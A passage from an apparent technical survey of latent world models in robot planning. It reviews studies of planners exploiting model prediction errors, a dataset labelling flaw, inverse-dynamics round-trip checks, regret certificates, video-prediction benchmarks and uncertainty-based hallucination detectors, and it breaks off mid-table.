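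These figures measure whether the dot or the cube ends up close enough to its goal. Like the other tests of image-based planners in this section, they count missed goals, not harm. Hitting the wall does not count as a failure in itself. Zhang and Li (2026) explain in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* that in Wall, a dot that runs into the wall stops there.

Tian and colleagues also counted how often a search found a working plan and then abandoned it. Their *adversarial rate* is the share of problems that the final plan fails, out of those solved by the plan from at least one iteration. On Wall, at least one iteration's plan solved 122 of the 148 problems, and the final plan failed 64 of those 122, or 52%. Wherever the researchers could compare the working plan with the final one, the model gave the final one the lower cost.

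They measured how often the final plan failed on problems that an earlier plan had solved, for 13 combinations of model, task and planner. The rate was between 14% and 68% in seven of them and at most 8% in the other six. The seven include three world models and two planners, so the effect isn't specific to CEM or to DINO-WM.

The rate overstates the net damage because it counts a problem as solved if the plan works at any one of the 30 iterations. On the cube task, the final plan failed on 25 of the 152 problems solved by this measure, a rate of 16%. But no single iteration solved all 152, and stopping at the best one would have raised success by only four percentage points.

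### A labelling error behind the worst case

In the Wall environment, DINO-WM receives each image along with the dot's position as numbers. Tian and colleagues found that the two disagree in the released training data. The dot moves two units per unit of action in the images, but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, so it predicted only half of the true change in position. The search exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large.

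The model's error on held-out recordings looked normal, presumably because those recordings contain the same mistake. When the researchers corrected the positions with the simulator and trained the model further, success rose from 39% to 82% and the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%. Using positions read from the images instead gave 85% success. The same extra training on the uncorrected data reached only 42% success on a sample of 50 problems, so the improvement came from the correction.

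The study's most dramatic result therefore came mostly from one flaw in one dataset, so it is weak evidence of how severe exploitation usually is. The flaw doesn't explain the losses on the cube task or on Reacher, a two-jointed arm, because LeWM learned those tasks from other recordings. The result still shows how a planner can turn an error that ordinary testing misses into a large loss. On a physical robot, commands that are too large could also be dangerous, but the simulator only recorded that the dot ended up in the wrong place.

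Better average predictions did not prevent exploitation either. In TwoRoom, recalculating some of LeWM's internal statistics cut its prediction error on held-out data from 0.066 to 0.012, but the adversarial rate rose slightly, from 7% to 10%.

### Why the bad plans were hard to recognise

Since the plans on Wall used oversized actions, one remedy is to limit, or *clip*, every action to the range found in the training data. Clipping raised success on Wall from 39% to 52%, still below the 56% that CEM reached after 11 iterations, but lowered it from 64% to 61% on the cube task and from 77% to 70% in TwoRoom. On the cube task, the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. Only 3% of the actions were outside the range before clipping, and clipping left the adversarial rate at 16%.

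Tian and colleagues then tried to identify failing plans before execution. For problems that CEM had solved at some iteration, they tested whether various scores could separate the later plans that still worked from those that failed. A result of 0.5 means a score did no better than chance.

| Information used | Wall | Cube task |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted ending to the nearest training image | 0.47 | 0.46 |
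| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Size of the largest action | 0.61 | 0.50 |

The share of actions outside the training range did slightly better on Wall, at 0.63, but scored only 0.56 on the cube task. The planner chose every plan for a predicted ending that looks like the goal, and the goal is an ordinary image. In 95% of the failing plans on the cube task and all but one on Wall, the predicted ending was as close to the training data as a real image is, so a check for strange-looking predictions would catch few of them.

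### Reading the actions back from the prediction

These scores are computed from either the predicted states or the actions alone, so they can miss a mismatch between the two. Suppose the planner commands a total movement of 10 units, but the model predicts that the dot moves only as far as commands totaling 5 units moved it in the recordings. The actions and the predicted image might each look normal when checked separately.

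*ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) adds a term based on this idea to the planning cost. It uses an *inverse-dynamics model*, a network that infers the action taken between two states, like the one Toso and colleagues used to train encoders. During planning, the network infers an action from each predicted step, and the added term penalises any difference between that action and the planned one. Seo and colleagues report that this improved planning across four world models and six tasks.

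Tian and colleagues changed what the network infers from the latent states. Their world models predict one latent state for every block of five actions, and many different blocks lead to the same place. Five moves of 1 unit take the dot as far as moves of 2, 0, 1, 0 and 2, so nothing can recover the individual moves from the states at the start and end of the block. A network trained on TwoRoom explained 96% of the variation in the sum of each block's actions, but predicted the individual actions no better than guessing their average. Penalising mismatches in individual actions therefore also penalises good plans.

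Their *round-trip check* compares only the sums. For a plan a with H blocks,

r(a) = (1/H) Σₜ ‖ g(ẑₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − s(aₜ) ‖²

Here ẑₜ and ẑₜ₊₁ are successive predicted latent states, g is the inverse-dynamics network, and s(aₜ) is the sum of the five planned actions in block t. The researchers trained g on encodings of real images, where the true actions are known. In the example plan, a block whose planned actions sum to 10, but for which g recovers a sum of 5, adds 25 to the total before averaging.

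The planner then ranks its candidates by

new cost(a) = predicted cost(a) + λ · r(a), with λ = β · σ(predicted cost)/σ(r)

where σ is the standard deviation across the candidates of the current iteration. Dividing by σ(r) puts the two terms on the same scale, as in ACID, and β sets how strongly the mismatch counts. Suppose a bad plan has a predicted cost of 1.0 and a mismatch of 4, and a good plan has a cost of 1.5 and a mismatch of 1. With λ = 0.3, the new costs are 2.2 and 1.8, so the good plan wins. The check doesn't have to label any plan as bad. It only has to add more to the bad plan's cost than the model's mistaken preference of 0.5.

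The network takes 5 to 15 minutes to train, adds at most 3.1% to planning time, and leaves the world model unchanged. The next table gives the share of problems solved by the final plan, without replanning. MPPI is similar to CEM but gives better-scoring candidates more weight. JEPA-WM combines DINO-WM's encoder with a different predictor.

| Model | Task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success without check | Success with check |
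|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM | Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM | Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWM | Push-T | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
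| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

On Wall with DINO-WM and CEM, the check also lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. Success was close to that of the model with corrected labels, even though the check used no information about the error. Simpler measures were less effective. Stopping CEM at its best iteration gave 56%, tripling the number of candidates gave 45%, and penalising disagreement among five predictors gave 61%.

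The check raised success in all seven combinations with a high adversarial rate, and the gain was statistically significant in five of them. It brought no significant gain in the other six, and success fell in five of these. The largest drop was 15 percentage points, for JEPA-WM on Push-T. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend first measuring the adversarial rate on about 50 problems and using the check only if the rate is high. This measurement requires executing every intermediate plan from the same starting state, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible with a physical robot.

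The gain on Reacher was only 4 percentage points. Its actions are torques on the joints, and the effect of a torque depends on the arm's position and speed, so the sum of five actions is a weaker guide to where the arm will go. The check suits tasks in which each action is a movement and the movements add up.

The inverse-dynamics check also can't detect every kind of error. If a model predicts that the robot drives through an obstacle, the predicted movement still fits the command, so the plan would probably pass. A plan would probably also pass if the encoder left out a person. The planner might also learn to exploit the inverse-dynamics network, since its output is now part of the score. Boney and colleagues had warned of this danger for any network meant to keep a planner away from a model's weaknesses.

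### How much replanning makes up for

Results for a single plan exaggerate the problem because most practical systems replan. Tian and colleagues repeated the main comparison using each benchmark's own replanning procedures. The version that reads back individual actions uses the same target as ACID but has the simpler network from the round-trip check, so it isn't a full test of ACID.

| | Wall | Cube task | TwoRoom |
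|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, single plan | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| … with individual actions read back | 64% | 71% | 78% |
| … with sums read back | 76% | 79% | 81% |
| CEM, replanning | 88% | 70% | 85% |
| … with individual actions read back | 76% | 75% | 83% |
| … with sums read back | 89% | 81% | 87% |

On Wall, replanning alone reached 88% success, and adding the round-trip check barely improved on that. This is partly because each search stops after 10 iterations, just before CEM's plans start to get worse. The check still raised the first plan's success rate from 54% to 66%, which matters if a robot can do damage before its second attempt. On the cube task, replanning did not make up for the bad plans, and the check raised success from 70% to 81%. A difference that large would be very unlikely by chance on 200 problems.

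Replanning can also hide how poorly a model chooses between plans. Zhang and Li executed all the candidates from the last round of CEM and compared the one that the model scored best with the average candidate. They ran a small search of 320 candidates and the full search of 9,000. These are their results for JEPA-WM, from 144 episodes per task:

| Task | Search | Replanning | Single plan | Best-scored candidate | Random candidate |
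|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | small | 90% | 62% | 56% | 34% |
| PointMaze | full | 91% | 77% | 76% | 77% |
| Push-T | small | 36% | 13% | 18% | 2% |
| Push-T | full | 68% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Wall | small | 55% | 27% | 30% | 4% |
| Wall | full | 88% | 74% | 74% | 72% |

In PointMaze, where a force moves a ball through a maze, replanning succeeded about 90% of the time with either search. After the small search, however, the last round contained a working plan in 90% of episodes, but the plan the model scored highest worked in only 56%. After the full search, the highest-scoring plan did no better than a candidate picked at random. By then CEM has narrowed its candidates to very similar plans, and the score doesn't predict which of them will work.

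Prediction errors were the main cause of the planner's poor choices in PointMaze but not in Push-T. Zhang and Li rescored the last candidates of the small search using the images they actually led to. This removed about 90% of the regret relative to a random choice in PointMaze, but less than 10% in Push-T, so the planner would have chosen badly there even with perfect predictions. This agrees with the evidence from TwoRoom that latent distance can be a poor measure of progress.

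### When more search helps

A longer search helped in every row of that table but hurt DINO-WM on Wall in the study by Tian and colleagues. These findings are compatible. The small search had only 320 candidates, about as many as one iteration of the full search, so the comparison could miss a peak in success between the two. Zhang and Li also used a different DINO-WM, which another group had trained for Wall. After the full search, its single plans succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 39% for the original version.

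Jia and colleagues also used that other group's models but reached a different diagnosis for Wall. The test that had traced most Push-T failures to the search did the same for 19 of 25 failures on Wall, where the model scored a known working plan better than every recorded candidate. In all 67 DINO-WM failures on Metaworld's robot-arm tasks, the model scored at least one candidate as well as or better than the working plan. In the 68 cases where CEM's lowest-cost candidate failed, its true cost was always higher than predicted, typically by a factor of 2.3.

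When Jia and colleagues quadrupled the number of candidate plans for DINO-WM, successes on Push-T rose from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, the larger search found plans with a lower predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43. With JEPA-WM, successes on Metaworld rose from 27 to 34, a change small enough to be chance. A larger search therefore doesn't always reduce successes, even where the model misjudges plans.

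The best evidence that model error causes the difference comes from an experiment by Jia and colleagues, who kept the Push-T tasks and the planner the same but stored the predictor's numbers at progressively lower precision. DINO-WM misjudged the known plan in 22% of the failures at full precision, 80% at 6 bits per number, and 100% at 3 bits. JEPA-WM was less affected by the loss of precision, and misjudged the known plan in most of its failures only at 4 bits or fewer.

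### Scoring a moment the robot never reaches

Some failures that look like model errors come from the way the planner scores candidate plans. Vesessook and Yang's *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (ICML 2026 workshop) examines planners that look H steps ahead but execute only the first K before replanning. Such planners usually score a plan by the distance to the goal after H steps, but the robot replans before it gets that far.

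In the doorway example, suppose the robot is two steps from the goal, and the planner looks five steps ahead and replans after every step. A plan that waits for three steps and then drives to the goal scores as well as one that drives there immediately and stays. If the planner picks the waiting plan, the robot waits for one step, and the next search can again pick a plan that starts with waiting. The robot may therefore never reach the goal, even if every prediction is correct.

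There are two simple alternatives. With z_g as the encoded goal image, the three scores are:

usual score: ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²
score at the last executed step: ‖ẑ_K − z_g‖²
running score: Σₜ ‖ẑₜ − z_g‖²

Vesessook and Yang tested models of the LeWM type. Scoring plans at the last executed step fixed the failures on Push-T and TwoRoom, and using running costs fixed the failures on much of a broader set of standard tasks. Someone who looked only at the original success rates might have retrained a model that was already good enough.

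Neither change was enough in a version of TwoRoom with a distant door, where the dot first has to move away from the goal. The best score based on latent distance or a learned value reached 26.5%. A planner that chose waypoints and left the short movements between them to a local controller reached 78.8% to 92.7%. Looking up the most similar recording also worked well, so the difficulty came largely from how the planner used the model.

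## Tests of video quality and model confidence as warning signs

Executing a plan is the surest way to find out whether the world model was wrong about it, but doing so on a physical robot can cause damage. Researchers have examined four possible warning signs that would be safer because they don't require execution: how realistic the predicted video looks, how well the model reproduces recorded robot runs, how large its prediction error is, and how confident it is.

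### Video quality and the CURE certificate

Three measures of video quality are common. *PSNR* (peak signal-to-noise ratio) compares a predicted image with the real one pixel by pixel, and a higher value means a closer match. *LPIPS* compares the features that an image-recognition network extracts from the two images, and a lower value is better. *FVD* (Fréchet Video Distance) compares the statistics of a set of generated videos with those of real ones, and a lower value is better. All three need real footage for comparison, so a robot can't compute them for an action it hasn't taken. They are useful only once that footage exists, for example when a developer is deciding which model to trust.

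In the study that introduced CURE, Kim and colleagues tested whether video quality is a sign of good decisions. They used four tasks: a ball has to cross a goal line despite a gust of wind, a simulated arm pushes a block, a simulated arm reaches for a point, and a robot pushes blocks around a table, both in simulation and on real video. For each scene, the model generates a video of the outcome of each action in a fixed set, and the planner then picks one action. The researchers scaled regret so that the best action in the set scores 0 and a random action scores 1 on average.

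They also controlled coverage. Most clips show a default action, such as the usual kick for the usual wind. Other actions make up 25% of the clips at high coverage, 5% at partial coverage and 0.5% at low coverage.

The study's alternative to video quality is a *certificate* derived from its regret bound. The bound itself is no use at decision time because it requires knowing the best action. The certificate instead compares the planner with each fixed action b in turn:

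certificate(b) = 𝔼[ û(chosen action) − û(b) ] − ε · ‖w_b − w‖

The first term is the model's predicted advantage of the planner's choice over b. The second term, a deduction for possible error, is the model's typical error ε, measured on held-out clips, multiplied by the difference between the coverage weights of b and those of the planner. The planner passes if the certificate stays above −τ for every b, where τ is the regret the user will tolerate. A version for single scenes leaves out the average and checks only alternatives that the recordings cover well enough.

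In the doorway example, there are 995 clips of the doorway and five of the wall. If the model wrongly rates the wall slightly above the doorway, the planner picks the wall. The wall's predicted gain over the doorway is almost zero and the deduction is 0.07 × 14.2, so the certificate is about −1.0 and the planner fails the check. If the model instead rates the wall correctly at 0 and has a typical error of 0.01, the planner picks the doorway. The doorway's predicted gain over the wall is 1 and the deduction is 0.01 × 14.2, or about 0.14, so the certificate is 0.86 and the planner passes.

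On the simulated table, 22% of decisions passed. Their average regret was 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. When Kim and colleagues instead trusted the 22% of decisions with the highest PSNR, those decisions were worse than the others, with regret of 0.49 against 0.26. One likely reason is that an accurate video of a poor choice still scores well. The recordings are full of the default action, so the model can predict it accurately even in a scene where a different action would be better.

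FVD was no better for comparing whole models. The standard model's videos scored as more realistic than those of the models CURE selected (an FVD of 22 against 80, where lower is better), but its regret was 3.1 times as high.

The certificate had a rank correlation of −0.67 with regret across all decisions. Among decisions made with the same trained model, it was −0.40, so part of the stronger correlation comes from telling good models from bad ones. The weaker correlation matters more for a robot that has only one model. PSNR's correlation within a model was only about −0.03. Certified decisions also had lower regret than the others with CogVideoX-2B, a much larger video generator (0.016 versus 0.245).

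The certificate is of little use for acting at low coverage, where it passes only 4% of decisions, compared with 25% at partial coverage and 37% at high coverage. Generating more videos does not make up for low coverage. Scoring 128 candidate actions instead of 16 lowered the standard model's regret from 0.45 to 0.30 at partial coverage, but at low coverage regret stopped improving after 16. Adding 300 clips of the missing actions, however, lowered regret at low coverage from 0.73 to 0.29. Collecting such clips on a physical robot would require executing those rarely tried actions, and the certificate doesn't indicate whether that is safe.

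The test also uses simpler decisions than most planners face. Each plan is a single choice from a short list, so the researchers can estimate how often it appears in the recordings, which is much harder for a sequence of 25 continuous actions. For the real videos, nobody could execute the actions that the robot had not taken, so a separate model scored their outcomes. Regret in all these tasks measures distance from a goal rather than harm.

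Other studies also found that realistic video is a weak guide to choosing actions. *World-in-World* (2025) tested video models inside agents that act and observe repeatedly, and found that how well a model responds to actions matters more for success than visual quality. *Beyond Visual Quality* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied models that propose actions together with videos of the consequences. Picking at random among several proposals from the same state gave a 68.9% success rate, and choosing well among them could raise it to 79.2%. Selectors based on visual quality, physical consistency or apparent progress recovered only part of that gain, and did so unevenly.

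### Replaying recorded robot actions

A more direct test is to give the model the commands that a real robot executed and compare the predicted video with the camera recording. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of this kind, built from 335 episodes. In one example, the real gripper closes beside a piece of fruit and lifts nothing, but the model's video shows it lifting the fruit.

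The tasks were picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. People remotely controlled two kinds of robot or performed the tasks with their own hands, in episodes of about two minutes. Around 40% of the attempts failed. Including failures matters because a model that always predicts success would do well on a benchmark of successes. Each model received the full list of commands but only the first real image.

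The benchmark scores four things from 0 to 100. *Physical state correctness* is the share of statements about the real outcome, such as "the green cup is grasped by the gripper", that also hold in the predicted video. A vision-language model checks each statement. *Spatial alignment* measures whether the arm and objects in the video are where they were in reality. The third score measures image quality around the hand and objects, and the fourth measures agreement across several cameras. In a test with 119 people and 128 pairs of predictions, the scores matched human preferences 88% to 93% of the time.

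The next table gives results for the AgiBot G2, a robot for which the researchers trained every model on 1,779 similar episodes.

| Model | Outcomes correct, first 30 seconds | Outcomes correct, full episode | Alignment, first 30 seconds | Alignment, full episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRASim | 56 | 42 | 54 | 38 |
| Ctrl-World | 51 | 38 | 57 | 29 |
| DreamDojo | 53 | 38 | 54 | 18 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53 | 33 | 67 | 25 |
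| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73 | 60 | 81 | 73 |

Even the best model got about a quarter of the outcomes wrong in the first 30 seconds. Its lead may be partly due to earlier training on the G2's predecessor, because the lead was much smaller on the other robot.

Models predicted the robot arm far better than the objects. Over the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89 on alignment for the arm and 45 for the objects, while IRASim scored 79 and 29. The same gap appeared in every model and every set of recordings. A viewer who judges these models by whether the arm follows its commands would therefore overrate them. In one drawer-pulling clip, the predicted arm moved almost exactly as the real one did, but the drawer stayed open in the video when the real robot had closed it.

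These errors are closer to physical harm than a missed goal in a maze, since a model that wrongly shows a firm grip on a cup gives no warning of a spill. But physical state correctness penalizes a model equally for showing a grasp fail when it would really succeed and for showing it succeed when it would really fail, so the scores don't give the rate of false successes. False successes are the dangerous errors for a planner because they make a bad plan look good.

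Duan and colleagues also recorded 60 episodes in which a trained policy controlled the G2. The policy's movements include hesitation, jitter and corrections that human operators seldom make. IRASim had the highest outcome score on these episodes, 62 to GE-Sim's 57, although the difference is within the margin of error. On full episodes with human operators, GE-Sim had led by 18 points. A model's reliability can therefore depend on who or what chose the actions. But the policy did not search the world model's predictions, so this part of the benchmark also contains no actions selected because the model predicted good outcomes for them.

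*Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) surveyed 160 benchmarks and found only four that carry a prediction through to an executed action.

### Prediction error and changes in appearance

If recorded outcomes are available, a developer can also compute the model's prediction error in latent space. Maes and colleagues used their stable-worldmodel platform to compare this error with planning success on Push-T. They planned on 256 trajectories from each of four sources: expert recordings used for training, expert recordings kept out of training, random movements, and random movements in scenes with altered colours, shapes and sizes. Errors grew as the scenes became less familiar. Within each source, though, the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped for both LeWM and PLDM, so no threshold on prediction error would have separated them well. This overlap fits Lu and colleagues'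 findings on error shared by all candidate plans, and Zhang and Li's findings on how much error replanning makes up for.

Maes and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs are the main cause of planning failures. To test this, they changed one visible feature of Push-T at a time and kept the models the same. The table gives the share of successful plans.

| Change | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
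| None | 51% | 51% | 20% |
| Colour of the pushing disk | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Colour of the block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Colour of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Size of the pushing disk | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Size of the block | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Shape of the pushing disk | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Shape of the block | 12% | 14% | 8% |

The colour changes are the clearest evidence because they don't affect how the block moves. Changing the background colour alone cut LeWM's success from 51% to 6%. A new size or shape can also change what a push does, so those failures may have come from unfamiliar physics rather than the scene's appearance. DINO-WM's success fell less, but it started at only 20%, so the smaller drop is weak evidence of robustness. All three models had done far better in the platform's main comparison, where LeWM reached 94%, so this test was hard even before any change.

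A change of this kind is visible before the robot moves, so comparing the current camera image with the training images could detect a repainted floor. This check would miss a bad plan that starts from an ordinary image, as the exploited plans in the simulator experiments did.

### Hansen and Wang's detectors

A warning about a particular plan has to come from something available at planning time, such as the model's own uncertainty. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, report strong results for signals of this type. They use *hallucination* for a prediction that looks plausible but departs from reality, and divide it into three kinds:

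- In *perceptual hallucination*, the encoder and decoder already get the current scene wrong. Shown an unfamiliar maze, the model may put the agent and goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.
- In *action-marginalized hallucination*, the prediction hardly depends on the action, so the model produces a likely video whatever the robot does.
- In *scene-diverging hallucination*, a rollout drifts into impossible events, such as a ball jumping back into play after a point in the video game Pong.

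Hansen and Wang assembled MMBench2, which contains 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, along with the actions, rewards and a working simulator for each task. The recordings mix expert play, random actions, deliberately disturbed expert actions and human play. The researchers trained a 350-million-parameter model of the Dreamer 4 type on 200 of the tasks.

Their detectors need no labels and no extra training. For a predicted latent state ẑ, the *round-trip residual* is

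u_r = ‖ ẑ − E(Dec(ẑ)) ‖

where Dec turns the latent state into an image and E encodes that image again. If ẑ corresponds to no image that the model can draw properly, it comes back changed. *Flow instability*, u_f, uses the fact that this model produces each frame by removing noise in several steps. It measures how much the model's estimate of the finished frame still moves between the later steps. *Inter-seed variance*, u_s, measures how much the predictions differ when the model starts from different random noise with the same history and action.

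All three signals rise when a lot is moving, whether or not the prediction is wrong. Hansen and Wang therefore divide each one by m, the typical change in the latent state per step.

Hansen and Wang tested the detectors on about 9,000 sequences of 24 frames that the model had not seen in training. They measured accuracy by how much the rollout's PSNR exceeded that of repeating the last real frame. Each detector's rank correlation with this measure was about 0.8 in magnitude, with higher uncertainty accompanying worse predictions. They then tested how well the signals identify two faults: ignoring the actions, and predicting no better than a frozen image. As before, a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

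| Signal | Ignores actions | No better than a frozen image |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual, divided by motion | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Flow instability, divided by motion | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Inter-seed variance, divided by motion | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Motion alone | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Distance to the nearest training examples | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.60 | 0.53 |

In the last column, motion alone does nearly as well as the detectors. This is probably because a frozen image is hard to beat when little moves, so slow scenes count as failures more often. The detectors also use this information, because they divide by motion. Without the division, flow instability scored 0.85, less than motion by itself. For ignored actions, the detectors add something beyond motion, but less than one might assume from the scores of 0.87 to 0.89.

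The table also compares whole tasks, not plans within a task. Every sequence in a task has the same number of training frames, so that number cannot separate good sequences from bad ones within it. The correlation of 0.8 likewise pools sequences from 200 tasks, so a signal can reach it by tracking how good the model is at each game. A warning sign for a robot that performs one task has to show which of its plans will fail.

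The detectors do respond to unfamiliar scenes. The average round-trip residual was 3.9 on ten tasks that the model had never seen, compared with 1.3 on ten familiar ones. Hansen and Wang then had a planner search for actions with a high residual, executed those actions in the simulator and added the results to the training data. After 50 such episodes per task, planning on the new tasks scored 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1. Data from random actions gave 0.228, and data from experts or human players gave 0.362. The exact ranking is uncertain because there were only three test episodes per task.

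In the CURE study, by contrast, collecting clips where the model was most uncertain gave a regret of 0.38, no better than recording more of the usual behaviour. Both studies used simulators, and they measured uncertainty differently. Model uncertainty can evidently point to missing data in some settings, but it isn't a reliable substitute for checking what the recordings contain.

### Why detection failed on optimised plans

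These results seem to conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, whose scores of 0.46 to 0.63 separated working from failing plans little better than chance. The two studies share one kind of signal, the distance to the nearest training examples, which scored 0.73 to 0.81 in Hansen and Wang's test and 0.46 to 0.47 in Tian and colleagues'.

Recorded actions, unlike a planner's, were not chosen based on what the model predicts. When the model gets a recorded sequence wrong, the predicted images may well look odd, and a detector can pick that up. A planner's search discards plans whose predicted endings look odd, so the errors that remain are those that produce a convincing picture of the goal.

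Tian and colleagues measured this selection during the search. On the Wall task with DINO-WM, they executed 50 of the candidate plans in a round of the cross-entropy method and compared their predicted and true costs. After 10 rounds, 85% of a predicted cost difference between two candidates also appeared in their true costs. After 20 rounds, 44% did, and the rest was model error. The model and task stayed the same, so the longer search must have caused the decline. However, the experiment tested predicted costs, and nobody has yet shown that an uncertainty detector's accuracy declines in the same way.

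Other differences between the studies could produce the same gap. Hansen and Wang's figures benefit from differences between tasks, whereas Tian and colleagues compared plans within a single task, and only on problems that the planner had solved at least once. Their comparison is much harder regardless of who chose the actions. The studies also define failure differently. A rollout can have a low PSNR and still lead to the goal, or look almost perfect except for the few pixels that show which side of the wall the dot is on.

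The detectors also differ. LeWM and DINO-WM predict the next latent state in one pass, without noise, so they have no flow instability or inter-seed variance to measure. The round-trip residual would require a decoder, which LeWM doesn't need for planning. Tian and colleagues' scores may simply have been worse. Their nearest equivalent to inter-seed variance was disagreement among five predictors. Penalising that disagreement improved planning on Wall, so uncertainty still helped somewhat during a search, even though no score could reliably sort the finished plans.

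The CURE results suggest that the search doesn't explain the whole gap. In CURE, a planner also chose the actions by their predicted outcomes, and the certificate still had a correlation of −0.40 with regret within each model. The certificate had two advantages, though. The planner chose from a short list instead of refining its plans over many rounds, and the certificate depends partly on how often the recordings contain an action, which no search can alter. Selection by the planner probably explains a good part of the gap, but we can't tell how much from the published figures.

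### An experiment that could decide

A fair comparison would change only the source of the actions. MMBench2 is well suited to this because every task has a simulator and the model already plans with the cross-entropy method. However, Hansen and Wang's search used only three rounds of 32 candidates. The experiment would need the longer search from Tian and colleagues' study, which used 30 rounds of 300.

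1. Choose one task and a set of starting states from the held-out recordings.
2. From each state, take the recorded actions, some random sequences, and the planner's best plan after 1, 3, 10 and 30 rounds.
3. Compute every detector for every sequence, then execute the sequence in the simulator and reset.
4. For each source of actions, measure how well the detectors separate accurate predictions from wrong ones, and successful plans from failures.
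5. Repeat for other tasks, and average the results without pooling the tasks.

If detection works on recorded and random actions but gets worse with every round of search, the search is causing the decline. If detection is already near chance on recorded actions within a single task, the high figures came mostly from differences between tasks. If it stays good after 30 rounds, Hansen and Wang's detectors are better than the scores that Tian and colleagues tried. The comparison should use predictions with errors of similar size, because large errors are easier to detect and may be more common with some sources of actions than others.

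A further run should add the detector to the planner's cost, to find out whether it still works once the planner optimises against it.

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) recommends a similar test, in which evaluators search for the actions with the highest predicted value, execute a safe subset of them, and report how far the results fall short of the predictions. If the model estimates its own uncertainty, the test should also measure whether refusing uncertain plans helps. To assess safety, the simulator would also have to record collisions and excessive force. Otherwise, a detector that gave no warning of them would be counted as correct.

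## Simulator tests of methods that make planning more cautious

A warning sign that can't reliably sort good plans from bad ones can still improve planning if it is part of the planner's score, as the round-trip check did on Wall. Researchers have also tried to make planners more cautious by penalising plans that the model is unsure about or that go outside the recorded data. Other methods change the model's training or its input image, or give the planner a predicted safety cost to keep low. With a few exceptions noted below, the tests took place in simulators.

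### Penalising disagreement between models

One way to account for a model's uncertainty is to train several models on the same data and subtract the disagreement between their predictions from the predicted reward. MOPO and MOReL, two 2020 methods for learning from fixed recordings, made this kind of pessimism popular. Pham and Bera describe MOPO as penalising uncertain rollouts and MOReL as training a policy in a deliberately pessimistic model. LOMPO, by Rafailov and colleagues, penalises uncertainty about latent states learned from images.

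Seyde, Schwarting and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Plan Optimistically*, give a formula that covers both caution and its opposite. Each of M models predicts a total reward Gᵢ for the same behaviour. Then

μ = (1/M) Σᵢ Gᵢ
σ² = (1/M) Σᵢ (Gᵢ − μ)²
score = μ + β·σ

A negative β makes the agent cautious. Suppose three models predict rewards of 9, 10 and 11 for driving through the doorway, and 18, 4 and 14 for a shortcut that nobody recorded. The shortcut has a higher average, 12 against 10, but also a higher σ, 5.9 against 0.8. With β = −1, the doorway scores 9.2 and the shortcut 6.1, so the agent chooses the doorway.

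The method relies on models agreeing where data are plentiful and diverging where they are scarce. Seyde and colleagues encourage this by giving each model different starting weights and a different order of training examples. But models can also make the same mistake. If y is the true reward, each prediction can be written as

Gᵢ = y + b + εᵢ

where b is the error that all the models share and εᵢ is the rest. The shared error b raises or lowers μ but cancels out of σ, so the penalty doesn't respond to it at all.

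Shared errors can come from the recordings. Every model trained on the mislabelled Wall positions could learn the same wrong rate of movement, and correcting the labels there helped far more than penalising disagreement among five predictors. Errors can also come from a shared encoder. If the encoder shared by Seyde and colleagues' models drops an obstacle, none of the models can take it into account. Similar networks also tend to fill gaps in the data in similar ways. If the robot moved freely in every recording, all the models may predict that it also moves freely through a wall.

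With a positive β, the agent seeks out disagreement to learn. In one test without reward, the agent had to leave an enclosure through a passage barely wider than itself. With a positive β, it escaped more often and covered more ground than Dreamer or the same agent with β = 0. Seyde and colleagues therefore train one policy to collect data optimistically and another, with β = 0, to perform the task. On a physical robot, this kind of exploration means trying the actions whose outcomes are least certain. But a cautious robot never collects the data that would correct its models.

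### Staying close to the recordings

A planner can also penalise predicted states that look unfamiliar. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, added such a penalty to DINO-WM. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the latent states of the world model's training images. It reconstructs familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly. The cost of a plan becomes

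cost = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖² + w · Σₜ ‖ẑₜ − R(ẑₜ)‖²

where R(ẑₜ) is the reconstruction of a predicted state and w sets the strength of the penalty. (Both terms are averaged over the numbers in the latent state.)

In the tests, a simulated arm pushed grains or a rope, or picked up and placed a cloth. The researchers kept the training sets small so that the world model would be imperfect. They measured the Chamfer distance, which compares the final arrangement of particles with the goal arrangement, and averaged it over five scenes per task. The next table gives the change in this distance compared with plain DINO-WM, so a negative figure is an improvement.

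| Weight w | Grains | Rope | Cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
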